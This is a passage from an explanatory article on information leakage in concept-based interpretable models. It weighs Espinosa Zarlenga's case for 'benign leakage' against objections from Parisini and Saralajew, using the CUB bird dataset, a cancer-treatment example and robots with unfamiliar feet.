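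The proposed alternative, *benign leakage*, requires the representation to keep the label information that the concepts lack, and to keep the information about each concept in the part that an intervention replaces. For the pedestrian frames, one output could encode whether a pedestrian is present, and a second, unnamed output could encode the pedestrian's position. Confirming that a pedestrian is present would then leave the position intact, and the label would still be correct.

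Espinosa Zarlenga encourages this separation by adding a training term that measures the label error after every concept has been set to its true value. In one experiment, a model with 22 of the 112 CUB concepts and 500 unnamed outputs reached 73.3% label accuracy and responded well to interventions. A leak-free model with the same 22 concepts reached 47.6%. The two models had almost the same area under the ROC curve for concepts, at 0.937 and 0.939.

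The unnamed outputs didn't displace the concepts either. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs. Without the extra training term, the average was only 2.0, and several leaky models hardly improved when they received true concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that leakage can make interventions ineffective, that the second condition is hard to measure or train for directly, and that concerns about spurious correlations are legitimate.

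Parisini and colleagues take the opposite view and consider a task unsuitable for a concept-based model if nobody can annotate the missing concepts. In their example, a model recommends cancer treatment from concepts such as tumour grade, but also needs information about whether the cancer has spread. If the model encodes that information in the grade, a doctor who corrects the grade may unknowingly change the information about spread too. Putting this information in a separate output would solve that problem, but the doctor still couldn't see why two patients with the same concepts received different recommendations. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model with an incomplete concept set can fully explain its predictions. However, a hard model can, because its label always follows from its visible concepts, even when the label is wrong.

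Whether a concept set is complete can also depend on how it is annotated. CUB's 112 concepts identify every species when annotated by species, but not when annotated by image. Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage can be benign, but want to know where the extra information comes from before attributing the accuracy to the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga's concept scores cannot show its source because they are based on species-level annotations, which a model can match without looking at the right part of the bird.

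The defence is strongest when accurate labels matter more than complete explanations, corrections leave the extra information intact, and new inputs resemble the training data. The robots with unfamiliar feet are an example of the last condition failing. A concept embedding model did encode their foot shape, since a classifier trained on these robots could read it with 99% accuracy. But classifiers trained on robots with familiar feet could read it with only 30% to 90% accuracy. The model's own inference layer had also been trained only on robots with familiar feet, and even with every listed concept corrected, the model did no better than the ordinary network without concepts.
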